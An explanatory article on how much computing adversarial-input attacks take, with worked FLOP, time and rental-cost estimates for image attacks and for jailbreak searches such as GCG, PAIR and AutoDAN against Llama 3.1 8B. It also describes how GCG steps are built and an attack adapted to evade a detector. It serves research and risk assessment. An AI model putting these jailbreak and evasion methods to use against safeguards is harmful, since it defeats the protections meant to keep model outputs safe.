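# How much computing an adversarial input attack takes, and why it ranges from seconds to weeks

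## What is an adversarial input, and what is being timed?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In most research the alteration is small. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example, the more common name for an adversarial input, as a sample that an attacker has modified very slightly to cause a misclassification, and notes that people often don't notice the modification.

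An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels the list has 150,528 entries, since every pixel has one brightness value each for red, green and blue. From these the model computes one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. An attack has worked once some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Write *x* for the original picture, *δ* for the change, *c* for the correct class and *f*(*k*, *x*) for the score of class *k* on picture *x*. The ideal attack is then the smallest *δ* for which

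*f*(*k*, *x* + *δ*) ≥ *f*(*c*, *x* + *δ*) for some class *k* other than *c*.

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) states the problem in this form and notes that it is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves it exactly and stays fast as the model grows. Practical attacks therefore aim for a good *δ* rather than the best one.

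Changing pixels at random is a slow way to find an adversarial input, so attackers usually use the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how the model's error changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Training uses much the same calculation to find how the error responds to each of the model's internal settings (its parameters), then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the error. The simplest method, which the German university HdM Stuttgart (2020) explains for students, uses only the sign of the gradient. The attacker adds a small fixed amount to each pixel where the gradient is positive and subtracts the same amount where it is negative.

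Suppose the fixed amount is 2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel at 120 with a positive gradient goes to 122, and a pixel at 87 with a negative gradient goes to 85. Nobody would notice either change. But the picture has about 150,000 such values, and the attack shifts every one in the direction that raises the error. The combined effect can be enough to make the model put the picture in a different class.

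Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind security researcher who has broken many published defences, explained this in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The single step is called the "fast gradient sign method". Projected gradient descent, which Carlini considers the right way to attack images, essentially repeats this step, usually between ten and a thousand times, recalculating the gradient each time. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, notes that iterative attacks usually produce better adversarial inputs than one-step attacks but take more computing time and more exchanges with the target model.

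### The terms of an attack

The perturbation limit, fixed in advance, is the largest change the attacker may make to the original input under a stated measure of distance. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. In Carlini's example, the attacker may change only the lowest three bits of each pixel value, which changes the pixel's brightness by at most 7 out of 255. Another measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a larger change to one pixel if the changes to others are smaller.

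A running time means little unless the limit on the change is also given. Every change that fits a tight limit also fits a looser one, so loosening the limit can only make the attack easier. Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits on 500 test images, using the root-of-squares measure with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Under their attack, the classifier got 92.6% of the images right with a limit of 0.5, 47.4% with a limit of 1.0, and 0.2% with a limit of 2.0.

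The attacker's aim also matters. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The targeted attack is at least as hard, since any targeted success is also an untargeted one. For some inputs, only targeted attacks are of much use. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that a speech-to-text system transcribed them as a phrase they had chosen. They remarked that getting the system to misspell "sentence" does little to help an adversary, and they counted a success only when the transcription matched the chosen phrase exactly.

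Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or has no contact with the model at all. Sending one input and reading its output counts as one query. An open textbook from eCampusOntario likens the querying attacker to a customer of an online prediction service who has no prior knowledge of the model's design or training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest for the no-contact case, in which entrants had to submit programs that would alter images to fool a classifier unknown to them, with separate tracks for untargeted and targeted attacks.

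### Seconds at one end

One summary of how much computing such attacks take is "seconds to weeks of commodity compute". Commodity compute is hardware that anyone can buy or rent, from a laptop to a few graphics processors (GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once). Carlini and Wagner use "commodity hardware" to describe a single NVIDIA 1080Ti, a gaming graphics card. The summary has no traceable author, so it is only as reliable as the timings that support it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a comparable range of the resources an adversary (in this case another AI system) might have, from a few passes through a neural network to a large computing cluster, but it doesn't include times.

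An attack described in *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took roughly one second per run on a free GPU from Google's Colab service. It started with a photograph of Healy Hall, on the Georgetown campus. MobileNetV2, a publicly available image classifier, labelled the photograph "castle" with 85.8% confidence, which Lohn considered a good guess because the model had no class for schools or universities. Lohn's program then used projected gradient descent to alter the image, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. The altered photograph looked the same to the human eye, but the model labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. Lohn wrote many versions of the program, none longer than 20 lines.

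Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that the computing needed for attacks on images is "almost 0", and that a thousand gradient steps take a minute or two on a model of reasonable size. He also said that ten steps can be enough against a model with no defence. At that rate, such an attack should take about a second.

Lohn's one-second attack was a white-box attack on a digital file. He attributes its speed to skipping the hard part of machine learning, which is training a model. He could skip it because he had an exact copy of the model he was attacking, and he compared this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of the same type. An attacker who cannot get a copy has to build their own model or work by trial and error on the deployed system, and both take longer. Lohn thought the doctored photograph had a good chance of fooling other classifiers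 too, but that getting them to label it "triceratops" specifically would have been harder.

### Weeks at the other

Nothing comparable supports the long end. No published attack appears to report days or weeks of commodity computing for one adversarial input, although that is a statement about a large and scattered literature and a counterexample may well exist. The closest figure on a single GPU seems to come from Croce and colleagues, who compared several white-box attacks on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs. Their running times depended enormously on the attack:

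| Time for all 500 images | Average per image |
|---|---|
| under 1 minute | under 0.12 seconds |
| 18 hours | about 2 minutes |
| 55 hours | about 6.6 minutes |
| 150 hours | 18 minutes |

Each average is the run's total time divided by the number of images, and it is slightly low because the experimenters skipped images that the model already got wrong. Even so, the slowest run, which took six and a quarter days, averaged about twenty minutes per image.

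Most attackers would also need less than those twenty minutes, because someone who only wants a misclassified picture can stop at the first success. Croce and colleagues wanted to know how robust each model was, which means looking for the smallest change that would fool it on every image. Such a search has no natural end. One attack in their comparison restarted from 10,000 random points around each picture and took 40 steps from each, or 400,000 gradient steps for one picture at one perturbation limit. Adding more restarts could extend the search on a single image to weeks, but the experimenter would be choosing that duration.

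### Four things a clock can measure

A reported time may cover one input, a whole test set, one-off preparation before the attack, or the human work of designing the attack. People quote all four as "the time an attack takes", but they can differ by factors of thousands.

One way to time an attack is to measure how long it takes to produce one adversarial input. *GreedyFool* (2020) presents an attack that works without gradients, and reports an average of 38 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 95 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The paper notes that the time depends, among other things, on how quickly the target model responds and what machine runs the attack, so the same attack would take a different amount of time in another setup. Counting queries instead does not solve the problem. In June 2026 Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues objected that evaluations of language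 models under a fixed query budget treat all attacks as if they needed the same amount of computing, when the amounts can differ by orders of magnitude.

The time per input is also ambiguous because a GPU can work on many inputs at once. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour to alter one recording, but processing ten at once reduced the time per recording to a few minutes, plus some individual adjustment afterwards. The shorter time is useful to an attacker who needs hundreds of recordings, but an attacker who needs only one still has to wait the hour. The rules in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* gave each program at most 500 seconds for a batch of 100 images. That is an average of at most five seconds per image, but it doesn't show how long one image would have taken alone.

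The longest times come from attacking whole test sets. Carlini and Wagner's evaluation covered 100 recordings with ten target phrases for each, or a thousand adversarial inputs. At an hour each, producing them one after another on one card would take about six weeks. They didn't need to work that way, but an attack that takes an hour per input can accurately be reported as taking weeks if the figure covers a whole test set.

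Researchers also run comparisons and repetitions that no attacker would bother with. The clearest accounting comes from a related attack, in which the adversary corrupts the labels on a model's training data and leaves the inputs alone. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) reports that its experiments took about 2,595 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), or 108 days on a single GPU. Most of that time was spent training some 3,490 models to see what the corrupted labels did to them. Carrying out the attack once takes ten minutes to train one preparatory model and 40 minutes to produce the labels, so the experiments took about three thousand times as much computing as a single attack.

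Timings that leave out one-off preparation understate the computing an attack takes. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) timed five programs that alter malicious software so that a detector passes it as harmless. Gym-malware was the fastest, averaging under 6 seconds per file, while the other four averaged between 88 and 169 seconds. But Gym-malware must first be trained, and the comparison did not count that time. If it had, Gym-malware might well be the slowest for an attacker with one file to disguise, though over thousands of files the training would add little time per file. The same applies when an attacker trains a stand-in for a model they cannot obtain.

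Sometimes nearly all the computing in an attack goes into preparation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how researchers beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by training an opponent specifically to exploit it. The training took less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and the opponent then won 97% of its games. This attack is only loosely similar to altering a photograph, because the opponent plays moves instead of editing an existing input. Still, a reader who knew only the time for one game would learn almost nothing about how much computing the attack took.

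Published running times rarely include human work. Lohn made his many versions of the triceratops attack in a single afternoon, so the human work took thousands of times longer than any one run of the program. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that he once broke a defence from a leading security conference in an hour or two. The defence had left the gradients at exactly zero, which gives an attacker no direction to follow. Carlini recognised the pattern from defences he had broken before, and once he had removed the cause, the attack worked very quickly. He called the case "abnormally easy", then partly retracted that. The hour or two doesn't include the years he had already spent on such problems, and a newcomer could plausibly need far longer to find the same fault.

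## How is the cost of an attack worked out?

Once an attacker has a working program, estimating the computing it needs is mostly multiplication. Nearly every attack repeats one step many times. The attacker may run the whole series again from another random starting point (a restart), and may have more than one input to alter. So:

total work = one-off cost + (inputs × restarts × steps × work per step)

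time = total work ÷ operations per second that the hardware achieves

Some of the computing is done only once, to prepare for the attacks, such as training a surrogate model (a stand-in for the target). An attacker who already has the target can skip this step. If preparation takes ten hours and each attack then takes one second, producing a single adversarial input takes just over ten hours, but producing 36,000 takes an average of two seconds each, including preparation.

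The part in brackets is an upper limit for an attacker who stops at the first success.

### Counting operations

Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Hardware makers quote speeds in TFLOPS, or trillions of FLOP per second.

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Running the model from input to output is a forward pass, and working back from the error to the gradient is a backward pass. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, estimated the cost of both with two widely used approximations:

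forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

backward pass ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition performed for each parameter on each token. The backward pass takes twice as much computing as the forward pass because it calculates both how the error changes with each layer's inputs and how it changes with each layer's parameters. Across all layers, each of these calculations takes about as much computing as the forward pass. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and needs only the first calculation, so a carefully written attack could skip roughly half of the backward pass. Published estimates tend to include the full backward pass.

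For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable language model from Meta, has about 7.5 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Generating a 256-token reply therefore takes 2 × 7.5 billion × 256, or 3.8 × 10¹² FLOP, which matches the figure Beyer and colleagues list.

The approximation is far too low for most image classifiers, because they apply the same parameters at many positions in the picture. ResNet-18, a common research classifier with 18 layers, has about 11 million parameters. Doubling that gives an estimate of 22 million FLOP, but a forward pass on even a tiny picture takes more than a billion. An accurate count for these models requires adding up the FLOP layer by layer.

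### A small picture

Suppose an attacker wants ResNet-18 to misclassify one photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. The assumptions are:

- The attacker has the model, so there is no one-off cost.
- The attack takes 100 gradient steps and no restarts.
- A forward pass takes 0.6 billion FLOP, and a gradient step (forward and backward) takes three times that, or 1.8 billion.
- The GPU achieves 10¹² FLOP per second.

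The total is 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

The 0.6 billion in the third assumption should be about 1.2 billion FLOP. It comes from *A Cross-Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2022), which gives 0.59 billion "FLOPS" for ResNet-18 at this picture size. Many papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, and this one seems to do so. *PASCAL* (2025) lists the same network's operations by layer in multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication plus one addition. The first layer produces 65,536 numbers, each from 27 inputs, which makes 1,769,472 multiply-accumulates. The same calculation for every layer gives a total of about 0.56 billion, close to the reported 0.59 billion. (*PASCAL*'s own total is much lower because it enters some later layers at a quarter of their proper size.) The reported figure must therefore be a count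 of multiply-accumulates, and doubling it gives about 1.2 billion FLOP. A gradient step then takes 3.6 billion FLOP, and the attack takes 0.36 seconds.

The assumed speed is deliberately low, at about 1% of a current gaming card's theoretical maximum. One tiny picture can't keep thousands of processing cores busy, and the program spends much of its time starting operations rather than doing arithmetic. An attacker with hundreds of pictures could process them together and use much more of the card's speed. However, Carlini's estimate of a minute or two for a thousand steps means 60 to 120 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.6 here. He may have had a larger model or larger pictures in mind.

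Restarts can outweigh all of this. Croce and colleagues tested an attack with 10,000 restarts, which would take 24 minutes per picture against this classifier at this speed.

### A passage of text

Attacks on language models usually have a different aim. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and the attacker looks for wording that gets an answer anyway, which people call a jailbreak. In one well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attacker adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps changing it until the model is likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here is". Assume that:

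- The attacker has Llama 3.1 8B, so again there is no one-off cost.
- One step takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the average that Beyer and colleagues report for GCG on this model.
- The search runs for 500 steps, the number they list for the original version of the attack, and has no restarts.
- The GPU achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. This is fifty times the speed in the picture example, because the model is large enough to keep the card busy.

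The total is 1.65 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes 55 minutes. A week at that speed is enough for about 180 such searches.

Ordinary research code would probably take longer than 55 minutes. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed up to 10 GPU-hours to run at most ten GCG steps on each of 200 prompts. In the slowest case, that is at least 18 seconds per step, compared with 6.6 seconds in the estimate here. The comparison is rough because their steps also included writing and judging a reply, but 500 steps could plausibly take two or three hours.

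The text search takes about 460,000 times as much work as the attack on the picture, or nearly a million times on the uncorrected count for ResNet-18. Some of the difference comes from running 500 steps instead of 100. Much more comes from the size of the model. Computing one gradient for a 100-token prompt takes about 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP, 1,250 times as much as for the picture. Each GCG step also takes about 73 times as much work as that one gradient, because text comes in separate units.

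An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter. There is no way to make the word "cat" slightly more like the word "dog" and still have a word to type. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help. GCG therefore uses it to draw up a shortlist. In the version that Beyer and colleagues ran, each step works like this:

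1. Compute one gradient, and use it to pick the 256 most promising replacements for each token the attacker may change.
2. Make 512 candidate prompts from that list at random, each with one token replaced.
3. Run the model on all 512 and keep the candidate that brings the wanted reply closest.

The third part takes nearly all the computation. Dividing 3.3 × 10¹⁴ by the computation needed for a forward pass on one token gives about 22,000 tokens per step, or 43 for each candidate. That is fewer than in a typical prompt, probably because Beyer and colleagues allowed for programs that reuse stored results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. If tokens could change gradually, as pixels can, the 500 steps would take about 45 seconds.

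Other attacks on language models also have to try candidates, but in different ways. Beyer and colleagues calculated the computing needed per step for five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The values in the last two columns below come from multiplying their figures by the maximum number of steps they ran (250 for GCG, half the original number) and dividing by the speed assumed above.

| Attack | What one step involves | FLOP per step | Steps | FLOP per run | Time |
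|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the prompt | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 20 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 39 seconds |
| BEAST | A search adds a token and keeps the 15 best versions | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 40 | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3 minutes |
| GCG | The attack tries 512 token replacements | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 250 | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 28 minutes |
| AutoDAN | The attacked model paraphrases a pool of 128 prompts | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 53 minutes |
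| REINFORCE-GCG | GCG, but with sampled replies as a guide | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 250 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 hour 57 minutes |

The computing an attack takes also depends on what the attacker counts as success. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Writing one reply takes about a ninetieth of the computing of a GCG step. Beyer and colleagues found that after 250 steps, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B was harmful for 37% of requests. After five steps, at least one reply out of 50 was harmful for 46% of requests. Running five steps and writing 50 replies takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a forty-fifth of the computing for 250 steps and one reply.

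Both success rates are probably too high. An automatic judge marked which replies were harmful, and when two people checked a sample of the replies it had marked as harmful, they agreed on only 54% to 59%. Still, an attacker who needs just one usable answer has little reason to run all 250 steps.

### Why the measures disagree

FLOP, running time, queries and money can each put the same attacks in a different order.

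Counting queries and counting FLOP give the most conflicting results. If a query means one full reply from the attacked model, GCG as Beyer and colleagues set it up needs one query, at the end, while PAIR needs 20. But GCG takes more than forty times as many FLOP as PAIR, because it does over a hundred thousand trial runs that never produce a full reply. A query count suits an attacker who pays for each reply or might get caught sending too many, but it leaves out all the computing on the attacker's own machine.

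FLOP counts are useful because they don't depend on the hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a ranking by FLOP also holds for time, energy and money, because each is FLOP multiplied by some factor. This holds if every attack uses the hardware equally well, but generating text uses it poorly. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and the GPU has to read nearly all of it from memory to generate each token. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card, can read 1.79 terabytes per second, so each token takes about 9 milliseconds and a 256-token reply takes 2.3 seconds. The arithmetic for the whole reply would take only 0.08 seconds at the speed assumed above.

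One GCG step takes as many FLOP as almost ninety replies, but only as much time as about three if the attacker asks for them one at a time. Generating many replies at once closes most of this gap, because each read from memory then serves all of them. Beyer and colleagues note in a footnote that saving FLOP saves time only with such measures. The 39 seconds for PAIR in the table is therefore almost certainly too short, since each step has to wait for two models to write text.

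Running time is also an incomplete measure, because it depends on the number of machines. The 180 searches that fill a week on one card would take 55 minutes on 180 cards, with the same FLOP count and rental bill. A single search is harder to speed up this way because each step starts from the result of the one before, although several cards could share the 512 trials within a step.

### Hardware speeds and prices

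The speed on a specification sheet depends on how precisely the hardware stores its numbers. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 cores running at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second. At one multiplication and one addition per core per cycle, that is about 105 TFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit numbers. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives the same figure, and 209.5 TFLOPS for a 16-bit format common in language models. NVIDIA also advertises the card at "3352 AI TOPS", which is 32 times the 32-bit speed. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic in which half the entries are zeros the card can skip, so dividing an attack's FLOP count by it would give far too short a time.

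The H100, a data-centre GPU, is several times faster. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats for the faster of its two versions, again counting skipped zeros, and half that when they aren't counted. The text example's 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second is 24% of the RTX 5090's 16-bit peak. An H100 running at 24% of its own peak would finish the search in under 12 minutes.

Both cards are easy to price by the hour. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, from a cloud provider that bills by the second, lists the RTX 5090 at $1.39 per hour and the faster H100 at $4.39, or from $2.69 on its cheaper "community" machines. The community price for the RTX 5090 is $0.69, according to Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr*. A second provider, Nebius, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported.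 For the 500-step text search, the bill comes to:

| GPU and provider | Price per hour | Time | Cost of one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Runpod community | $2.69 | 12 minutes | $0.52 |
| RTX 5090, Runpod community | $0.69 | 55 minutes | $0.63 |
| H100, Runpod | $4.39 | 12 minutes | $0.85 |
| H100, Nebius | $4.50 | 12 minutes | $0.87 |
| RTX 5090, Runpod | $1.39 | 55 minutes | $1.27 |

At Runpod's standard prices, this attack costs less to run on the more expensive card. The picture attack would probably cost less on the cheaper one, because it can't fully use even the smaller card and would gain little from a bigger one. On an RTX 5090 at $1.39 per hour, it costs about a hundredth of a cent per picture, so one hour's rent covers 10,000 pictures.

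These amounts will soon be out of date. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the market price of an H100 at $6.62 per hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, by which time on-demand H100s had sold out. Prices have since risen again. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, citing Ornn Data, put the rise in H100 rents since January at 35%. Even if every price in the table doubled, one text search would cost less than three dollars.

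Renting an RTX 5090 for a week costs $116 to $234 at Runpod's two prices. Someone who already owns the card pays only for electricity. At its rated maximum of 575 watts, the card uses about 97 kilowatt-hours in a week and about half a kilowatt-hour in one text search.

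## With the model in hand, how much does the attack method matter?

An attacker who has the model needs no computing for preparation, so nearly all the computing goes into gradient steps. Depending on the method, one picture may take a single step or as many as four million. Published times per picture differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, even on the same hardware and network. Most of that gap comes from the task, since finding some small change that works is quick, but finding the smallest one can take minutes.

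### Repeating one step

The fast gradient sign method takes one step and stops. Write *ε* for the perturbation limit, measured here as the largest change to any pixel value, and ∇*L*(*x*) for the gradient of the model's error at picture *x*. The altered picture is

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*))

where "sign" is +1 or −1 for each pixel value. The whole limit is used up at once. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and no gradient attack can take less. The drawback is that the gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of *x*. After a move of size *ε* in thousands of pixels, the best direction may well be a different one.

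Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute *x*ᵢ₊₁ = clip(*x*ᵢ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ))), where *α* is the step size.
3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times, or until the model gets the picture wrong.

Clipping keeps the picture inside the limit. If the limit is 8 and the steps have pushed a pixel from 120 to 131, clipping sets it back to 128. With the root-of-squares measure, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and clipping shrinks the whole change whenever it exceeds the limit.

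The step size determines how much of this is needed. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) used a version without the random start and set *α* to *ε* divided by the number of steps, so the picture could only just reach the limit. Croce and colleagues took 40 steps of *ε*/4, enough to travel ten times as far as the limit, so the attack can reach the limit early and use its remaining steps to move along it.

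An attack on a model with no defence can succeed in as few as three steps. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) cites an early result in which three steps cut the accuracy of leading ImageNet classifiers to about 2%.

Restarts help when a series of steps gets stuck, but they can also greatly increase the computing an attack takes. Croce and colleagues used up to 10,000 restarts because another team had needed that many to break one defence.

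### Searching for the smallest change

Projected gradient descent looks for a change within a given limit, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works.

DeepFool pretends that the model's scores change in straight lines. As before, *f*(*k*, *x*) is the score of class *k* and *c* is the correct class. Let *g* be the gradient of *f*(*k*, *x*) minus the gradient of *f*(*c*, *x*), which describes how fast the wrong class *k* gains on the correct one as each pixel changes. If the scores really did follow straight lines, the smallest change that brings the two classes level would be

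*δ* = [*f*(*c*, *x*) − *f*(*k*, *x*)] / ‖*g*‖² · *g*

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of *δ* comes to the correct class's lead divided by ‖*g*‖. So if the correct class leads by 2 points, and moving a distance of 1 in the direction of *g* would close the gap by 10, a move of 0.2 is enough. DeepFool does this calculation for every wrong class and moves towards the nearest. The scores don't actually follow straight lines, so it then recalculates from the new position, and repeats until the model's answer changes.

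This usually takes few steps, but each step takes a lot of computing because it needs a separate gradient for every class. That means ten backward passes per step for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a thousand for the usual thousand-class version of ImageNet, unless the program considers only the most likely classes. Sheatsley and colleagues describe the computation needed for all these gradients as largely overlooked.

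The Carlini-Wagner attack puts the size of the change and the success of the attack into one quantity, then uses gradient steps to make that quantity as small as possible:

‖*δ*‖² + *λ* · max(*f*(*c*, *x* + *δ*) − *f*(*k*, *x* + *δ*), 0)

Here *k* is the wrong class that currently scores highest. The part after *λ* is the correct class's lead over *k*, which drops to zero once *k* catches up.

The number *λ* sets how much the lead counts relative to the size of the change. If it is too small, the search ends with a tiny change that doesn't fool the model, and if it is too large, the change works but is bigger than necessary. The right value varies from picture to picture and isn't known in advance, so the attack repeats the whole search, lowering *λ* after each success and raising it after each failure. Pang and colleagues allowed 9 rounds of up to 10,000 steps, for a maximum of 90,000 steps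 per picture. Croce and colleagues allowed 40 rounds of up to 100,000 steps, for a maximum of four million.

Croce and colleagues' own attack uses the fact that many image classifiers behave like a patchwork, with scores that follow straight lines inside each patch. Within a patch, a standard optimisation method can find the smallest successful change. Checking every patch would solve the whole problem exactly, but there are far too many, so the attack starts from a picture that already fools the model and samples patches around it, moving closer to the original whenever it finds a smaller change. On CIFAR-10 it checked up to 400 patches from each of three starting points, with about 500 optimisation steps per patch. That allows about 600,000 steps per picture, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network.

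### Milliseconds and minutes

Pang and colleagues recorded how long each attack took per picture on NVIDIA's Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU, while testing a way to detect adversarial inputs. They attacked ResNet-32, a classifier with 32 layers. The times below are for the network with ordinary training, averaged over CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Attack | Average time per picture |
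|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.0019 seconds |
| Repeated steps, untargeted | 0.0033 seconds |
| Repeated steps, targeted | 0.0041 seconds |
| Saliency-map attack, which changes one pixel value at a time | 29 seconds |
| Carlini-Wagner | 45 seconds |
| Carlini-Wagner, with high confidence in the wrong class | 65 seconds |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted to evade a detector as well | 700 seconds |

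Carlini-Wagner took about 24,000 times as long as the single step. The time for the saliency-map attack is harder to explain. It took at most 100 steps, each needing a gradient for every class, but a thousand gradients would take only about two seconds at the speed of the single-step attack. The program may have processed pictures one at a time while the faster attacks ran in batches, or it may have been inefficient.

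The last two rows are for attacks with stricter goals. A high-confidence attack must make the wrong class lead the correct one by a set margin, while the basic attack only needs a tie. This requirement added 20 seconds. Evading a detector adds another condition to the quantity the search must reduce, which brought the time to almost 12 minutes.

Croce and colleagues' times, given earlier, are longer. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had no defence and got 446 of the 500 test pictures right before any attack. The table shows how many of those 446 each attack turned into errors, calculated from the accuracies they report. It covers a tight limit of 0.1 and a looser one of 0.4, in the root-of-squares measure. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, a change of 0.1 moves each value by about half a brightness level out of 255, and a change of 0.4 moves each by less than 2 levels.

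| Attack | Total time | Time per picture | Fooled at 0.1 | Fooled at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | under 0.12 seconds | 85 | 342 |
| Projected gradient descent, 10,000 restarts | 18 hours for each limit | about 2 minutes | 108 | 373 |
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 100,000 steps per round | 55 hours | 6.6 minutes | 99 | 400 |
| Croce and colleagues' own attack | 150 hours | 18 minutes | 101 | 397 |

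The extra hours added very little. At the looser limit, DeepFool fooled the model with 342 pictures in under a minute, and Carlini-Wagner fooled it with only 58 more in 55 hours. Croce and colleagues also ran Carlini-Wagner with a tenth as many steps per round, and it fooled the model with 399 pictures, one fewer than the full run.

Restarts did slightly better, raising the number of pictures that projected gradient descent fooled at the looser limit from 355 with a single starting point to 373 with 10,000 restarts. The 10,000 restarts took 18 hours, so one start for all 500 pictures would take about six and a half seconds at the same pace. The Carlini-Wagner run still fooled many more pictures at that limit, in less time. At the tight limit, projected gradient descent fooled a few more pictures than Carlini-Wagner.

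The 18 hours are also not quite comparable with the other totals, because they cover only one limit on the size of the change, and projected gradient descent has to run again for each new limit. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and Croce and colleagues' own attack each give the size of the smallest change they found, so one run shows how many pictures the attack succeeds on at every limit. Croce and colleagues tested this classifier at five limits. At the same pace, projected gradient descent would take about 90 hours for all five, longer than Carlini-Wagner needed.

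### Tighter limits, chosen targets and measuring robustness

A tighter limit makes the attack succeed less often, but each gradient step takes no longer. If projected gradient descent takes 18 hours at both limits in the table, that is about 10 minutes of computing for each fooled picture at 0.1 and less than 3 minutes at 0.4. For some pictures, there may be no successful change within the limit, however long the attack runs. The attacker can't easily tell these pictures from ones that just need a longer search.

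Choosing a target class also leaves the work per step almost unchanged. To push a picture towards class *t*, the attacker computes the error as if *t* were the correct answer and moves each pixel in the direction that lowers it:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = clip(*x*ᵢ − *α* · sign(∇*L*ₜ(*x*ᵢ)))

The only differences from the untargeted version are the minus sign and the class used to calculate the error. In Pang and colleagues' timings, the targeted version took about a quarter longer, 4.1 milliseconds against 3.3, even though its target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. Part of the difference may come from the extra pass needed to identify that class.

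Those timings probably understate how much computing it takes to aim for a particular wrong class. The attack runs a fixed number of steps whether or not it succeeds, so the timings don't account for the extra steps or looser limit that a particular class might need. Still, a targeted attack can be fast, as Lohn's one-second triceratops attack shows.

Searching for the smallest change that fools the model increases computing time far more. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, Carlini-Wagner took nearly 14,000 times as long per picture as the untargeted repeated-step attack, partly because each search takes more steps and partly because it repeats the search to find a suitable *λ*.

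An attacker rarely needs the smallest possible change. If a change of 2 brightness levels per pixel is already invisible, reducing it to 1.8 doesn't help. The attacker can also choose a picture that is easy to attack. But someone measuring a model's robustness has to include pictures that are hard to attack, and these take the most computing because the search runs to its end.

A failed search also proves very little, because the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. Croce and colleagues found an extreme case in a digit classifier trained to resist attacks. At one limit, the model still classified at least 53.6% of the pictures correctly under every rival attack they tried, but only 3.2% under their own. The additional hours were well worth it for anyone relying on that model, but they matter much less to an attacker, who could already fool over 40% of the pictures with existing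 methods.

### Counting time as part of the attacker's budget

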